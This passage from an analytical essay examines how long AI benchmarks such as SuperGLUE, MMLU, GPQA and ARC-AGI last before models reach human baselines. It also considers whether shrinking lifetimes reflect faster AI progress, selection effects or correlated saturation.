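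Nobody seems to have counted the forgotten benchmarks of the 1990s, so the size of this effect is unknown. Papers with Code doesn't help much, because the number of benchmarks in Ott and colleagues' data only starts to rise in 2013. The two long intervals show that some tests from the 1990s lasted for decades, but not that most did.

Recent charts also leave out benchmarks that nobody uses, because these can't saturate and so have no completed interval. Ott and colleagues found that the most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as all the others together. For image datasets, the figure was 5%. If researchers counted unused benchmarks as open, recent lifetimes would look longer.

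The shortest lifetimes may be missing too. On the Epoch AI podcast, Tom Adamczewski described developing MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an AI system has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Adamczewski had meant it to be very hard, but models saturated many of the early tasks during development. A team in that position might abandon the benchmark, and its lifetime of less than zero would never be recorded. Greg Burnham argued in the same conversation that a benchmark saturated on release is still worth publishing, because the result shows what models can do.

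Researchers could avoid most of this selection by choosing the benchmarks before knowing how long they lasted. For instance, they might take every dataset from one conference in 2005, 2015 and 2023 and follow each one to saturation, abandonment or the present day.

### Harder tests should last longer

Benchmark designers now aim for very low scores at release. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models start between 0.1% and 10%. It also describes a "-200%" approach from Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, in which questions are so hard that models would still score zero after becoming three times as good. The paper states that benchmark lifetimes have shrunk from years to months, but it has no data of its own on this.

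*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that no model scored above 3% on the benchmark in May 2025. One version of o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 but 3% on ARC-AGI-2, where scores below 5% were generally too close to noise to be meaningful.

If models improved at a constant rate, harder tests would last longer. Similar lifetimes could therefore mean that models are improving faster and designers are making correspondingly harder tests. The table shows the initial gap between the best model and the human baseline, divided by the time it took to close. The starting scores come from the original papers or from results soon after release.

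| Benchmark | Released | Best early score | Human baseline | Months | Points gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 2019 | About 71 | 89.8 | 20 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 2020 | 43.9% | 89.8% | 39 | 1.2 |
| MATH | 2021 | 6.9% | 90% | 38 | 2.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 2023 | 38.8% | 81.2% | 13 | 3.3 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | 3% | 60% | 11 at most | At least 5.2 |

The rate rises with each benchmark in this table, although the intervals lengthen and then shorten. The rising rate is better evidence than the intervals that AI progress has sped up. But the table covers only five benchmarks, and points on different tests are not equivalent.

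*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that designers decide how a test's difficulty is distributed. If most tasks are about equally hard, scores will jump when models reach that level, whereas the same improvement in models will raise scores gradually if difficulty is spread out.

The scoring rule can have a similar effect. *ARC-AGI-3* squares the ratio of human actions to AI actions. If people need 10 actions to finish a level, a system scores 1% if it takes 100 actions, 25% if it takes 20, and 100% if it takes 10. Going from 100 actions to 20 therefore adds only 24 points, while going from 20 to 10 adds 75.

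### One model can end several intervals

The confidence intervals above treat each benchmark as independent evidence. But o3 was the first model to pass the usual human baselines on ARC-AGI-1, GPQA Diamond and MMMU, so a single development project set the end date for three of the 14 benchmarks. BERT and its successors set the end dates for SQuAD 2.0, GLUE and SuperGLUE.

Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together. Krakauer found this for all five benchmarks with fitted growth curves, even though they test different abilities. Deveci and Ataman found the same for benchmarks that test the same type of reasoning. The effective number of observations is therefore smaller than the number of benchmarks, and the uncertainty is even larger than calculated.

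In the podcast, Burnham described three waves of this kind. Around the time of GPT-4, models mastered many of the easier tests of language and question answering. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, then saturated several mathematics tests. Most recently, coding agents began to complete tasks that designers had expected to stay hard.

With waves like these, a benchmark's lifetime depends partly on when it comes out. GPQA appeared ten months before o1 and 13 months before o3, while ARC-AGI-1 appeared five years before o3. Measured to the same o3 announcement, their lifetimes differ by 48 months. That difference comes entirely from their release dates and doesn't show which test was harder for o3.

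### Comparing benchmarks with their successors

Comparing a benchmark with its successor removes some of these differences, since both usually test the same subject in a similar format.

| Earlier and later benchmark | Earlier interval | Later interval |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 and SQuAD 2.0 | 19 months | 9 months |
| GLUE and SuperGLUE | 14 months | 20 months |
| ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 | 61 months | 11 months at most |

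The later benchmark saturated sooner in two of the three pairs. If the earlier and later benchmarks were equally likely to saturate sooner, the later one would do so in at least two of three pairs half of the time.

Strong systems usually appear sooner for a successor benchmark. Teams that had spent two years building systems for SQuAD 1.1 could quickly adapt them to SQuAD 2.0. The second interval may therefore be shorter because researchers were better prepared, even if the test was harder and the underlying technology was improving no faster.

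This matters most for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes five years of slow progress on ARC-AGI-1, then six months of very rapid progress. A competition with a $1 million prize pool began in June 2024, and o3 passed the human baseline that December. ARC-AGI-2 had attention from the start. Its competition began on 26 March 2025 and drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

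Much of the apparent shortening from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 could be due to a long period when few people were working on the first test. Counting ARC-AGI-1 from the start of the large competition would reduce its interval from 61 months to six, less than the nine to 11 months for ARC-AGI-2. This start date is not obviously better, since an earlier contest took place in 2020 and o3 was not a competition entry.

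Entrants in the 2025 competition did not reach human level either. The winner scored 24% at $0.20 per task. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% at $15.72 per task. The competition may have drawn attention to the benchmark, but large commercial models ended the interval.

The human baselines for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 also differ. The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed updated* points out that the 98% on the ARC-AGI-1 leaderboard is one person's score, while the 100% for ARC-AGI-2 is a panel's combined result.

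The post estimates from the published counts that the average person solved at most 53% of the tasks used to rank models. GPT-5.2 passed that mark about nine months after the benchmark's release. The estimate may understate what people can do, because participants had only 90 minutes and were paid $5 per solved task, so they could earn more by skipping difficult tasks.

Ott and colleagues compare two image-classification tests with the same release date: CIFAR-10, which has 10 categories, and CIFAR-100, which has 100. CIFAR-10 saturated first, and CIFAR-100 had still not fully saturated in their data. Since the release date is the same, the difference must come from the tests themselves or from how researchers used them. Any comparison between years has to separate the effect of such differences from the effect of time.

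### Benchmarks that lasted

Some benchmarks released since 2015 have lasted for years. Besides ARC-AGI-1, HellaSwag, MMLU and MATH, the clearest example is ActivityNet, a 2015 test of understanding human activities in video. In Deveci and Ataman's collection, no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had reached 80% on it by August 2025, ten years after its release. None had reached 80% on EgoSchema either, a 2023 test that uses long videos filmed from the camera wearer's point of view.

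Both are weaker counterexamples than they seem, because the collection includes only scores that the three companies reported. A company that seldom runs an old video test can't record its saturation. The 80% threshold is also unrelated to human performance on either test.

GPQA is a better example of a recent test that remained useful, although it counts as short-lived under the human-baseline rule. Burnham said that it survived the arrival of reasoning models, while some mathematics tests that were supposed to be hard did not. Burnham attributed this to the effort put into GPQA, since several experts reviewed each question and experts from other fields tried to answer it.

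These cases suggest that benchmark lifetimes vary widely. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, a page about the group's combined index of AI capabilities, states that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Under the human-baseline rule, five of the 12 benchmarks since 2015 in the calculations above saturated within that range, three took less than a year, and four took more than three years.

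### Published tests of the trend

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a survival analysis of AI benchmark lifetimes or a regression of lifetime on release date. Standard tools such as the Cox model could estimate how release date affects the chance of saturating at a given age, while accounting for subject, size and initial difficulty.

In its data, *Code Lifespan Survival Analysis (CLSA)* found that longer and more deeply nested lines of source code survived longer, an effect that did not appear in an ordinary regression on lifespan. An ordinary regression on benchmark lifetimes could similarly hide a real change, or show one that doesn't exist.

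The regression by Akhtar and colleagues comes closest. It accounts for 88% of the variation in their saturation index, but because it uses a single snapshot, it can't separate the effect of a benchmark's age from that of its release date.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the related claim that AI itself has been improving faster. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, they found strong evidence that progress had sped up compared with a straight line from 2023 onwards. The best fit was usually a pair of lines, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration.

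If models improve two to three times as fast on a test of fixed difficulty, they should close the same gap in a third to half the time. That would fit the short intervals since 2023. But the three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can train models on the results. Epoch AI cautions that progress in other subjects may not have sped up as much. The study also doesn't measure how much harder designers have made their tests in response.

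Epoch AI also had to allow for more frequent model releases, which can look like faster progress. They affect benchmark intervals too. If new models come out every six months, the first score above a human baseline appears on average about three months after the necessary ability exists. With monthly releases, the delay is about two weeks. More frequent releases alone could therefore shorten an interval by two and a half months, more than half the difference between the medians for 2015–2019 and for 2020 onwards.
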